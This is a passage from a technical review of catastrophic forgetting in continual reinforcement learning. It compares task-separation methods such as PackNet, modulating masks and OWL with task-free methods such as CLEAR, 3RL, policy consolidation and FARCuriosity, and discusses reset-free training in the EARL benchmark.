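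Most standard evaluations would miss or blur such a drop. Continual World tests every 20,000 steps, and its forgetting score uses only the results at the end of each task and the end of the sequence. CORA averages each result over 20 successive tests. On Procgen, these span five million steps, which is as long as the agent trains on one game. Continuing evaluation would count the rewards lost during the drop if the old task occurred while the agent was still recovering.

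### How much the difference between tasks matters

De Lange and colleagues found that larger changes between tasks deepen the stability gap. They trained networks on handwritten digits and rotated the images further for each of three tasks. Increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points. The average minimum accuracy on earlier tasks fell much more, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

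*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trend for lasting losses in classification. The network forgot more of its first task when the last task shared fewer classes with it. Moving a similar task further from the first one in the sequence also increased forgetting.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. In the thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023, posted online in August 2026), Graham trained agents to cross a graph in as few steps as possible. Each agent practised for 2,500 episodes on one graph and 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first. Across 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself.

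This is weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved would also count as having forgotten. Every test began at the same node, and the results varied by thousands of steps. The agents also stored their values in a table, so the experiment could not show how similarity affects interference between situations in a neural network.

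### How much the algorithm matters

Nolle and colleagues compared three algorithms on a simulated car that learned four kinds of parking: perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees, and parallel. Each task lasted 500,000 steps. PPO, which discards experience after using it, lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first change of task. So did Drama, which learns a model of the world and trains a PPO agent inside it.

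SAC kept the skill until about 1.25 million steps. Its replay buffer held the latest million steps, so it still contained all the experience of perpendicular parking throughout the second task. At 1.25 million steps, that experience made up a quarter of the buffer, and by 1.5 million it was gone. In an experiment with only two tasks of this length, SAC could have appeared not to forget.

This seems to conflict with Continual World, where SAC did badly when it replayed all past experience. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the cause was the network that estimates values, which had to handle old and new tasks at once. The parking tasks were also more alike and shared a reward design.

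EWC helped PPO only a little. Backward transfer was −0.904 without it and −0.764 with the best setting Nolle and colleagues tried, so the agent still lost most of what it had learned. They tested penalty strengths from 0.5 to 10, while Wołczyk and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100,000 and chose 10,000. Penalty strengths are not directly comparable across algorithms, but a stronger penalty might have preserved more of what the agent had learned. It might also have slowed new learning, since forward transfer fell from 0.062 to 0.031 when the strength rose from 1 to 10.

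The order of the tasks affected learning as well as forgetting. Agents that began with parallel parking, the hardest task, later reached lower success rates on the other three than agents trained on each of those tasks separately. In another experiment, Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random at every reset. All three algorithms then did about as well on each task as when they trained on it separately, so their networks had enough capacity for all four. This schedule prevented the losses seen in the fixed sequence, but it requires access to every task from the start.

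## Separate masks and output heads for each task

EWC penalises changes to weights that an old task needs, but later training can still change them. A localisation method prevents this by keeping each task's knowledge in its own weights, units or output head. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the current loss depends on it, so training on task 2 cannot change weights that only task 1 uses. If task 2 also uses some of task 1's weights, the program can freeze them. The agent's outputs on task 1 then stay the same however long it trains on other tasks, as long as it can select the right weights for task 1 again.

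### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fitted several image-recognition tasks into one network this way. Their method repeats four steps.

1. The network learns a task.
2. In each layer, the program sets the smallest of the newly trained weights to zero, usually 50% or 75% of them.
3. The remaining weights train a little longer to recover the lost accuracy, and then the program freezes them.
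4. The next task trains the zeroed weights, and also uses the frozen ones.

A stored mask records which weights each task uses. To return to task 1, the program switches off every weight that later tasks added.

Suppose the two-weight model, which predicts w1 + w2 for A and w2 for B, has learned A with both weights at 0.5. If the program zeroes w2 and retrains on A, w1 rises to 1 and is frozen there. Training on B can then change w2 without affecting A, because A's mask switches w2 off. If the program zeroes w1 instead, w2 rises to 1 and is frozen there, so B's prediction stays at 1 when the right answer is 0. Freezing protects old tasks, but the frozen weights may make a new task harder to learn.

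PackNet had the best results in Continual World, but Wołczyk and colleagues set it up in advance for 20 tasks, with 5% of the weights for each. A 21st task would have had none left. If each task instead kept a quarter of the weights still free, the network would never run out completely, but the tenth task would get 1.9% of the weights and the twentieth 0.1%. *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning* (2020) points out that the number of tasks is often unknown. On handwritten digits, PackNet needed up to 3.32 times as many weights as a network trained on all the tasks together to reach the same accuracy.

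When the list of ten tasks repeated, the program treated hammering as a new task and gave it another head and another 5% of the weights, so half the capacity went to skills the network already had. Wołczyk and colleagues also protected only the policy. The network that estimates values could still forget without affecting the test scores, because only the policy acts during tests.

### Modulating masks

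PackNet trains the weights and then divides them up. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, never train the weights at all. They start with a backbone, a network whose random weights W stay fixed for good, and learn a score S for every weight in each task. The mask M is 1 where the score is above zero and 0 elsewhere. The network then computes its output with

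W ⊙ M,

which means that each weight is multiplied by its own mask entry. Learning a task consists of finding which random weights to leave switched on.

For example, a backbone might have two weights, 1 and −1, that both receive an input of 1. The mask (1, 0) gives the output of 1 that task 1 needs, and the mask (0, 1) gives the −1 that task 2 needs for the same input. Both tasks use the same two weights, and learning the second mask doesn't change the first.

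Ordinary gradient descent can't train the scores, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, which makes the true derivative zero. The program instead calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask entry and uses it to update the score. If a weight increases the loss, its score falls, and the mask removes the weight once the score drops below zero.

Independent masks can't help each other, so the researchers also tried combining them. For a new task, each layer uses the scores

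β₀S + β₁S₁ + … + βₖSₖ,

where S is the new set of scores, S₁ to Sₖ are the frozen scores from k old tasks, and the β are positive weights that add up to 1. Training changes only S and the β. In the equal version, every set starts with the same weight, so after nine old tasks the new scores start with only 0.1. In the balanced version, the new scores start with 0.5 and the old ones share the rest. When the task ends, the program stores the combination as one new set of scores.

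Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues tested these methods on several task sequences. In the CT-graph, the agent follows a branching path of images, and each task puts the reward at the end of a different branch, so the agent may need to take opposite actions at the same image in different tasks. In MiniGrid, the agent crosses small rooms with walls or lava. The table shows the total reward or success over repeated tests on all the tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

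| Sequence | Plain PPO | EWC with a head per task | Independent masks | Equal combination | Balanced combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-graph, 8 tasks | 147 | 661 | 701 | 702 | 717 |
| CT-graph, 12 tasks | 378 | 1,565 | 1,535 | 1,545 | 1,558 |
| MiniGrid, 10 tasks | 299 | 959 | 1,380 | 1,358 | 1,405 |
| Continual World, 10 tasks | 54 | 9 | 247 | 272 | 237 |

EWC did about as well as the masks on the CT-graph but much worse elsewhere. The Continual World figures come from only three runs and have wide margins of error, between 125 and 167 for the successful masks. On/off masks failed there, with a performance score of 20, so the researchers used each positive mask score as a multiplier instead.

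The combinations mainly sped up new learning. In the eight-task CT-graph, forward transfer was 0.67 for the balanced version and −0.23 for EWC. Only the equal combination learned all eight tasks in a harder sequence with increasingly long paths, where an agent acting at random would find the most distant rewards about once in 177,147 episodes. However, at some branching points in a new task, the equal combination began with a strong preference for the wrong action, because its old masks came from tasks that had rewarded that action.

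The researchers also tested the agents on Procgen. On levels the agents had not trained on, the equal combination scored about 12,400 and CLEAR, a replay method, scored about 8,400. On training levels the gap was much smaller, 12,500 to 11,700. CLEAR works without task labels, whereas a task oracle identified the current game for the masked agents in both training and testing.

Combining every old mask becomes less useful as the collection grows, since most of them may be irrelevant to the new task. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) compare a summary of the new task's states, actions and rewards with stored summaries of the old tasks, and combine only the masks from the most similar ones. On 28 CT-graph tasks, the average score during learning was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for the balanced combination. On 16 MiniGrid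 tasks, it was 0.73 compared with 0.55. Picking the same number of old masks at random lowered the scores to 0.35 and 0.36, so the choice of masks mattered. In Continual World, the method did slightly worse than the balanced combination, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.53. It had no measured forgetting on any of the three sequences, but it also relied on known task boundaries.

### One state with two right answers

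Storing both answers is not enough. Suppose that in a certain state, task 1 pays 1 for going left and task 2 pays 1 for going right, and that each task is in force half the time. A policy that sees only the state must go left with the same probability p in both tasks. Its average reward is

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Two perfect masks on disk don't raise this figure if the agent has no way to choose between them. With the right choice every time, the average is 1.

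Failure to identify the task looks like forgetting on a graph of scores, but it needs a different fix. An experimenter can tell the two apart by giving the agent the task label. If its average score jumps to 1, the agent still had the knowledge but had failed to identify the task. If it still goes the wrong way in task 1, it has forgotten the correct direction or never learned it.

An agent that remembers its rewards can also use them to work out the task. If the task stays the same for ten steps, an agent that goes left first, and switches to right if it gets no reward, earns 9.5 out of 10 on average. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "real drift" for task changes like these, where the same observation now requires a different action. In virtual drift, only the observations change, so a single policy can still choose the right action for all of them.

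### OWL and the choice among heads

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called OWL for such conflicts. The paper calls the conflict "interference", although more capacity would not remove it as long as the network sees only the state. OWL has shared layers that turn an observation into useful features, and a separate output head for each task. It uses EWC to protect the shared layers and empties the replay buffer whenever the task changes.

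During tests, OWL receives no task label. It treats the choice of head as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each head predicts future reward, and OWL compares the chosen head's prediction with what happens. OWL then becomes more likely to reuse heads that predict accurately, even within the same episode, whether or not they have just earned the most reward.

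The first experiment was a physical version of the left-right example. One task rewarded a pendulum for pointing to +90 degrees and the other for pointing to −90. The agent trained on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps. An agent with one head and a shared replay buffer settled at 0 degrees, a compromise that was wrong for both tasks. OWL performed nearly as well as two separately trained agents when it was told the task, and did almost as well when it had to select a head itself.

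Kessler and colleagues then used two sets of five MiniGrid mazes. Agents trained on each maze three times, for 750,000 steps each time. These are the final scores over ten runs.

| Agent | Five single-wall mazes | Three single-wall mazes, two with locked doors |
|---|---|---|
| One head with shared replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told the task | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing a head | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, told the task | 0.45 | 0.40 |
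| A head and a replay buffer for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the first set, OWL lost 0.26 when it had to choose a head, because it misidentified tasks. Without EWC, performance dropped from 0.85 to 0.45 even with the right head, because separate heads protect only the last layer and the shared layers beneath it had changed. In the second set, choosing a head did no harm, and the results varied so much between runs that the difference of 0.03 means little.

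The evidence for the bandit itself is weaker. Picking a head at random at every step also worked well, perhaps because an agent in a small maze can often reach the goal by alternating between several sensible policies. The bandit's advantage over random choice had a p-value of 0.06 on the first set, which Kessler and colleagues call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference on the second set was not significant. Kessler and colleagues also warn that the bandit may favour heads trained on rare rewards, since a head that predicts almost no reward usually has a small error. In the later comparison by Nath and colleagues, OWL averaged 0.15 on the CT-graph and 0.21 on MiniGrid, slightly below agents that learned every task from scratch.

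### What the program has to know

These methods need up to three kinds of information, at different times.

- The task boundary, during training. PackNet must know when to prune and freeze, a masked agent when to start a new set of scores, and OWL when to add a head and empty its buffer.

- The task identity, whenever an old task returns. PackNet and modulating masks need it to select a mask. OWL can do without it in tests, but needs it in training to go on with the right head. This requirement is still common. *TSN-Affinity* (2026), a method that learns from recorded experience and uses a separate mask for each task, also receives the identity at test time.

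- The number of tasks, if capacity is fixed. Without it, PackNet can't tell how much of the network each task may keep. Modulating masks avoid this problem by storing more data for every new task.

### Detecting the task

Several methods try to infer this information. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) combines modulating masks with a detector called SWOKS, which regularly measures the distance between the latest batch of actions, rewards and internal features and an older batch. If these distances become significantly larger, SWOKS signals a task change. It then runs each old policy to check whether the resulting data match a known task, and creates a new mask if there is no match.

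Trying out the old policies takes time, but an agent may have no alternative when tasks differ only in their rewards. Dick and colleagues give the example of an agent in a square arena with a reward in one of the four corners. When the reward moves, the agent can find it only by visiting the corners.

The program also detects a new task late, because it first needs data from that task. In the two-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.5, ten updates on B shrink w2 from 0.5 to 0.0005. Freezing A's weights at that point would preserve the damage. SWOKS therefore backs up the current mask every 50 training iterations and restores the backup when it detects a change. It also switches detection off for the first 50,000 steps of a task, because a policy that is still learning changes the data it collects.

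In a CT-graph test with four tasks, each seen twice, SWOKS appeared to learn them all, while a single network without labels could not maintain its performance on all four. In MiniGrid, SWOKS treated the second task as the first, which did not hurt performance, and identified the third as new but failed to learn it. The results depend on the margin by which distances must grow. The detector separated the CT-graph tasks with a margin of 10%, but treated all four as the same task with a margin of 40%.

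*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) gives each task its own policy network and its own autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If at least one autoencoder reconstructs the current images well enough, the agent uses the policy paired with the best one. Otherwise, it creates a new policy and autoencoder. The system kept its skills across three MiniGrid tasks and across three Atari games, while an ordinary agent lost them completely.

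It makes this choice once, at the start of each episode, and assumes that the task stays the same until the next reset, so it doesn't have to detect task changes during an episode. It also assumes that a new task looks different, so it would fail on the left-right example. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) has the same limitation because it reuses an old head if the new task's states resemble those seen before and otherwise adds another.

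A learned selector can also forget. *CARL-CXR* (2026), a system for classifying chest X-rays, keeps separate modules for each task but trains one shared selector on the tasks in turn. The selector becomes the main source of drift, so the system replays stored features from old tasks to keep it stable.

### A stream with no clear boundaries

The tasks given to SWOKS and the autoencoder system changed abruptly. Gradual change is harder. Suppose the best output in some state rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a million steps, falls back to 0 over the next million, and keeps repeating.

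A detector that compares each batch of 10,000 steps with the previous one measures a shift of only 0.01, which it will probably treat as noise, so it never opens a second module. The first module keeps adapting as the change continues to 1, and it overwrites its answer for the early conditions, as an ordinary network would.

A detector that compares new data with a record from when the module opened will eventually detect a gradual change. If it opens a new module at each difference of 0.2, it opens about five as the target rises from 0 to 1. But the first module keeps training until the second opens, and by then it outputs 0.2, so it is wrong when the early conditions return. A backup doesn't solve this, because a gradual change has no moment just before it when the backup could be made.

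On the way down, the program should reuse the old modules. If it doesn't recognise them, it adds five duplicates, and after 100 full cycles it has about 1,000 modules for a range that five could cover. For a network with a million weights, scores stored at the usual 32 bits take up 4 megabytes per module, or 4 gigabytes in all. Nath and colleagues reduced storage sixteenfold by rounding every score to −1, 0 or 1, which slightly increased forgetting (by 0.04 on the CT-graph). Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of masks and then learning further tasks only as combinations of existing ones. Both methods would slow the growth, but the program would still need a way to identify duplicate modules.

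### Where separation works well

Many real tasks come with labels. A factory robot may receive a work order that specifies the next part, and a software agent may know which program it is operating. The system then doesn't have to infer when the task changes or which task it faces, and separate masks and heads give strong retention at low risk. An operator can add a new task without retesting the old ones because the old policies compute exactly what they did before, which EWC can't guarantee.

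Separation also prevents later learning from improving old skills. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that training on varied tasks can improve performance on earlier ones. Methods with a shared output head kept this benefit, but those with separate heads lost it. An operator who mainly wants to keep old skills unchanged may accept that loss.

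The labels must also change with whatever determines the right action. If the robot's gripper wears down, the work order still names the same part, but the best movements slowly change. A frozen module can't adapt to the wear, and one that keeps training will overwrite what it learned when the gripper was new.

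## Methods that receive no task labels

Many changes that an agent may meet, such as a worn gripper, don't come with a new task label. A method is task-free if it receives neither task identities nor signals of task boundaries. Pan and colleagues list task-free reinforcement learning as an open problem because most methods assume separate tasks with clear boundaries. Methods that drop this assumption still need to protect old knowledge. They may store old experience, infer the task from recent events, keep slowly changing copies of the policy, or apply a rule that creates boundaries.

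### Half new experience, half old

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEAR, which usually trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. The new half lets the agent learn a new task quickly, and the replayed half keeps old tasks in training.

Without labels, the program can't reserve buffer space for each task, so it uses reservoir sampling. Every stored sequence gets a random number between 0 and 1, and when the buffer is full, the program keeps the sequences with the highest numbers. These numbers don't depend on age, so the buffer is always a uniform sample of the agent's whole past. In the parking experiment, SAC's buffer held only the latest million steps, and eventually contained no data from perpendicular parking. After all four tasks, about a quarter of a reservoir of the same size would still have been data from that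 task.

Old experience comes from an old policy, which may have chosen actions that the current policy would avoid. CLEAR corrects for this with an algorithm called V-Trace. If the old policy μ took action a in situation h, and the current policy is π, the update for that step has the weight

min(cap, π(a|h) / μ(a|h)).

An action whose probability was 0.5 under the old policy and is now 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. The cap keeps a few steps with very large ratios from dominating an update. Similar weights, multiplied together along the sequence, determine how much later rewards count.

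CLEAR also adds two cloning losses on replayed steps. One is KL(μ ‖ π), which penalises the current policy for moving away from the stored action probabilities. The other is the squared difference between the current value estimate and the stored one. Behavioural cloning in the fine-tuning experiments copied a single frozen policy. CLEAR instead stores the policy's action probabilities with each step, so it doesn't need a rule for when to freeze a copy.

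Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in DMLab, a set of first-person 3D environments. Training cycled through the tasks, while separate test runs measured performance on all three throughout. Each score below is an average of these tests over the whole of training, so even a temporary drop in performance lowers it.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
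|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks together | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

One network could learn all three tasks together, so the poor results from training on them one at a time came from forgetting, not from a conflict between the tasks. CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance. Replay contributed more to the improvement than cloning did.

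Training on new experience mattered most when the agent met an unfamiliar task. When the researchers inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle, CLEAR learned it equally well whether it appeared early or late. An agent trained only on replayed experience did markedly worse the later the task appeared, because the task then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

The buffer could be much smaller than the agent's history. In a run of 900 million frames, buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well. A buffer of 5 million allowed slightly more forgetting, perhaps because the network overfitted the few examples it was repeatedly trained on. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress, a method that uses EWC to consolidate each task into a second network. Both other methods received the task boundaries.

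These are strong results for a simple method, but a uniform sample contains less of each past task as training continues. A task that occupied 10 million of 900 million frames makes up 1.1% of the replayed data, and its share keeps falling if it doesn't return.

### Smaller buffers and other learners

Replay without labels also works with less storage. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. It replaced DreamerV3's buffer of recent experience with two buffers, one for the latest 262,144 observations and one for a random sample of past experience. Together, the two buffers were about a tenth the size of CLEAR's smallest buffer.

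On six Atari games in sequence, this method reduced forgetting nearly twentyfold compared with a standard DreamerV3 that had the same total storage, but it learned more slowly. In Frostbite and Seaquest, the standard agent reached higher peak performance while training on each game, then lost that performance when the game changed.

The agent received no labels, but the researchers used knowledge of the tasks to scale its rewards. They ran each game separately beforehand and chose a fixed reward scale for each, from 0.001 in Crazy Climber to 1 in Boxing. Without this step, the games with the largest rewards dominated learning. An agent that meets unknown tasks would need an automatic way to set the scale. Alyahya and colleagues also acknowledge that a limited buffer must eventually lose old samples if the tasks don't return.

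Replay also helps learners that don't use gradient descent. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) trained networks by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that scored well. These networks also forgot old tasks. Replay reduced the drop in performance after each task switch, but a small amount of it only partly preserved the old skills.

### Inferring the task from recent events

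Replay can't resolve a conflict in which the same observation requires different actions, as the shared-replay agent showed in OWL's pendulum test.

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, added a memory of recent events. Their method, 3RL, combines replay with SAC and a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. At each step it computes

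z = RNN(recent states, actions and rewards).

The policy then chooses its action based on the current state s and this summary z, and the value network also receives z. For example, if the agent pulls a door handle and earns no reward, the summary changes, and the policy can respond by pushing. Without a task label, the recurrent network learns to extract whatever helps predict rewards and choose actions.

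Caccia and colleagues tested 3RL on the ten Continual World tasks and on 20 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, which Continual World is based on. In both tests, it had the highest average success rate of the continual learners, including versions that received task labels or had separate heads. On the 20 tasks, it also matched a version that trained on all of them together.

Joint training left many tasks unsolved, which made it easier to match. In the ten-task sequence, the continual learners made progress on only four tasks. Networks trained separately on each task were still best overall, though 3RL learned faster than they did on three of those four. The result is good evidence that a recurrent summary can be more useful than a task label, but it does little to show that 3RL can retain many difficult skills.

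The researchers also looked for the source of the advantage. The recurrent network did not help on single tasks or keep the weights more stable. Methods with less disagreement between the gradients in a batch tended to perform better, with a correlation of −0.75. This fits the idea that the summary lets one network treat similar states differently in different tasks. But the correlation doesn't establish the cause, since better learning might also reduce the disagreement.

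3RL's policy receives no task labels, but its training depends on knowing when the task changes. As Meinert and colleagues point out, the program stores the current task's experience separately from that of earlier tasks. This allows at least 20% of each batch to come from the current task, whereas sampling equally from all tasks would leave only 10% for the tenth. Sampling recent experience more often could remove the need for task boundaries, because recency can be measured without them.

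The formal setting also assumes that each task stays constant for a while, never returns, and changes for reasons the agent can't influence. Dick and colleagues later tested 3RL on a simulated running robot whose conditions changed every 40,000 steps, with a faulty joint in one task and wind in another. 3RL settled on a policy that worked fairly well in all four tasks. Dick and colleagues argue that SWOKS, with its separate masks, was more robust to conflicts.

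### A chain of slower and slower policies

*Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) uses a chain of eight policy networks and stores no old experience. Only the first network chooses actions and learns directly from rewards. Each of the others learns to resemble its neighbours, so new behaviour gradually spreads down the chain, while older behaviour further down limits how far the first network changes.

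The networks change at different speeds because each one has a penalty for moving away from its own previous version. For network k, the penalty is

β × ω^(k−1) × KL(new πₖ ‖ old πₖ).

With the usual settings of β = 0.5 and ω = 4, the strength rises from 0.5 for the first network to 8,192 for the eighth. A brief change in conditions therefore affects the early networks much more than the late ones. The program applies the same rule at every update and needs no signal to start consolidating. It needs only eight networks, however many tasks the agent meets.

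In the first experiment, simulated robots alternated between two versions of a task every million steps, for 20 million steps. Policy consolidation helped most when the two versions differed in the size of a humanoid robot's legs. None of the standard PPO agents learned to control both bodies, while the agent with policy consolidation kept improving on both. On single tasks, it did as well as the PPO agents or better.

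The main score covered only the current task, so a high score could reflect either retention or fast relearning. A further test measured performance on one humanoid body while the agent trained on the other. Performance dropped quickly after each switch for all the policies, including the slow ones. The chain therefore seems to have helped the agent recover and improve over repeated switches without keeping the old skill ready for use.

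Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that matching single actions does not guarantee a coherent sequence of movements. A second reason may be that the program compares the policies in states that the first network currently visits. Like kickstarting, it therefore does not directly protect behaviour in states that the agent has stopped visiting.

The method also worked when the tasks switched more slowly, but much faster switching made learning difficult. This is surprising because rapid alternation usually prevents forgetting. The two bodies may have required incompatible actions that one network could not choose between without a label or a memory of recent events.

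The clearest evidence for policy consolidation under gradual change comes from a self-play experiment with no discrete tasks. Two simulated ants learned to wrestle while the same network controlled both, so each ant's opponent changed throughout training. The final agent with policy consolidation beat almost all its earlier versions. Several PPO agents lost to a substantial share of theirs, which suggests that they had forgotten how to handle older styles of play. PPO agents with a strong penalty on change showed little forgetting, but they were weaker than the consolidated agents throughout training.

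### Rules that create boundaries

Some methods are not given the boundaries between tasks and must infer them. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* suggests monitoring the difference between expected and obtained rewards, which should rise when a task changes abruptly. Gradual change could also raise this difference, but in that case the stream has no separate tasks to identify.

Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, argue that methods without task labels still depend on the experimenter's criterion for a task boundary. They trained one network to imitate another whose weights drifted smoothly. When they divided the same drift into more pieces, keeping total training the same, the first network retained different parts. A method can therefore appear to forget more or less depending on where researchers divide the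 data stream.

Like EWC, the boundary-free version of Memory Aware Synapses penalises changes to important weights, but it measures a weight's importance by how strongly a small change in it would alter the network's output. As Meinert and colleagues describe it, the method updates these estimates when the loss levels off, using a small buffer of difficult examples, and averages the new estimates with the old.

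Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where a plateau often means that the network has learned the current task. In reinforcement learning, a plateau may mean that the agent is stuck. For example, consolidating Rainbow at its plateau of 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge could make it harder to learn the later rooms. In the CT-graph test of SWOKS by Dick and colleagues, the single network using this method could not maintain performance on all four tasks. The method can't produce different outputs for identical observations.

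Hwang and colleagues proposed FARCuriosity to remedy RND's forgetting. It uses separate novelty predictors, called modules, and creates a boundary when the agent is suddenly surprised.

- If the current bonus is more than 10 times its running average for the module, the program stores the module and starts a new one. It keeps the current observation as a key for finding the stored module later.
- The program skips this step if the observation already has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with a stored key. This avoids opening too many modules.
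- If the similarity with a key reaches 0.99, the program stores the current module and recalls the one that belongs to the key.

RND's fixed target network computes the features for these comparisons. The store holds up to 800 modules. When it is full, a new module replaces the least recently used one.

The table shows average scores after 100 million frames in seven of the 16 Atari games, along with how much the picture varies during play.

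| Game | Picture variation | PPO without bonus | RND | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 30.4 | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Jamesbond | 30.4 | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
| Wizard of Wor | 14.2 | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| Frostbite | 10.5 | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 377 | 479 | 564 |
| Freeway | 7.2 | 29.0 | 21.3 | 25.1 |
| Star Gunner | 6.0 | 25,983 | 27,064 | 26,491 |

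The gains were largest in Jamesbond and Frostbite. Each result comes from only three runs, so small differences mean little. In Freeway, the program never opened a second module, so its 18% gain over RND must be due to chance. The gain in Breakout was also 18%, so it could be due to chance too.

FARCuriosity did worse than RND in Montezuma's Revenge. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it divided the game in the wrong places, since the agent saw few different rooms. In Wizard of Wor, FARCuriosity filled all 800 places in its store and still scored below RND. The number of modules was not clearly related to the improvement in score or to how much the picture varied.

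Less forgetting may not explain all of the improvement in Jamesbond. A new predictor has random weights and therefore large errors, so opening a module also creates new bonuses that can encourage exploration. Opening modules at random moments would help separate this effect from the benefit of protecting old predictors. The policy is still a single PPO network, and FARCuriosity does nothing directly to prevent it from forgetting.

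### What resets still provide

Meinert and colleagues distinguish task-free learning from non-episodic learning, in which the agent gets no resets. Learning can be one without being the other. The main experiments with CLEAR, ARROW, 3RL, policy consolidation and FARCuriosity all used episodes, so they don't show whether these methods would work without resets.

In CLEAR's experiments, tasks changed after a set number of episodes. Because each episode began with a reset, the buffer held many examples of the early situations in each task. If episodes last 1,000 frames, a run of 900 million frames contains 900,000 starts, and a random sample of 5 million frames includes about 5,000 of them. If the agent starts only once and never returns, the chance that this start is still in the buffer at the end is about 0.6%. Uniform sampling therefore protects common situations much better than rare ones,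 and ARROW's random sample has the same weakness.

For 3RL, the task stayed the same within each episode, and the agent could identify it again after every reset. In one long stream, the task could change while the recurrent summary still reflected the old one. The summary might also contain no useful evidence. For example, if an informative reward arrives once every 5,000 steps but the history covers only the last 1,000, the agent will usually have to act without that reward in its history.

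Policy consolidation compares its networks on states that the agent currently visits. Because of resets, these states include the early ones of the current task. If an agent reached a distant region and stayed there, the penalties would no longer act directly on its behaviour near the start. The self-play experiment tested gradual change in the opponent, but each match still began with a reset.

The boundary-free version of Memory Aware Synapses has a different problem without resets. A stuck agent may keep seeing the same few states until its loss levels off. The method would then treat the weights behind this unhelpful behaviour as important and protect them, making the behaviour harder to change. A reset would give the agent other experience before that happened.

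FARCuriosity can use a stored module only when the agent sees something very similar to that module's key. In Jamesbond, the agent can't turn back, so it needs a reset to see an earlier scene again. If the game never reset and the scenery kept changing, FARCuriosity would keep adding modules and, after 800, begin discarding the oldest. Discarding them would do no harm if the agent never returned to those scenes, but it would matter if a route back appeared much later.

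One exception is PT-DQN, which combines slow and fast value estimates. Researchers have tested it in a continuing game world without task labels, boundary signals or resets.

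## Robots trained without resets

A simulator can reset a robot instantly, but in a laboratory someone has to put objects back by hand. Robotics researchers have therefore tried to train agents with very few resets, and standard algorithms usually do much worse under these conditions. Forgetting could be the reason, since resets make the agent rehearse the early part of a task. But resets also free stuck agents and keep them in a small part of the environment, so the drop in performance could have other causes.

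Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem formally and built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks.

### Scoring a policy and scoring a lifetime

In EARL's basic setting, the agent starts from a single sampled state and then acts without interruption. At each step t, the learning algorithm chooses an action and outputs its current best policy, πₜ. The action need not come from that policy, because the agent may have to explore.

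Deployed evaluation scores the policy. Its value is

J(π) = expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …,

where r(j) is the reward at step j of a test that begins in a state from the start-state distribution. The agent does not learn from these tests. To score a whole training run, Sharma and colleagues add up how far each policy falls short of the best possible one, π\*:

Σ [J(π\*) − J(πₜ)], summed over the training steps t.

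A low total means that the algorithm found a good policy early and kept it.

Continuing evaluation ignores πₜ and scores the rewards the agent collects while it learns:

limit of (1/h) × expected value of [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(h)] as h grows without end.

Deployed evaluation suits a robot that finishes training before it starts work, while continuing evaluation suits one that learns on the job, such as a cleaning robot that should keep the house clean while it learns.

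The framework also covers occasional resets. At every step, the environment changes as usual with probability 1 − e and jumps to a new starting state with probability e, so resets come every 1/e steps on average. Ordinary experiments have a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so e is between 0.001 and 0.01. For a real robot, Sharma and colleagues consider a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reasonable, which would require a person to intervene once every few hours or days.

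### A running cheetah and a swimming fish

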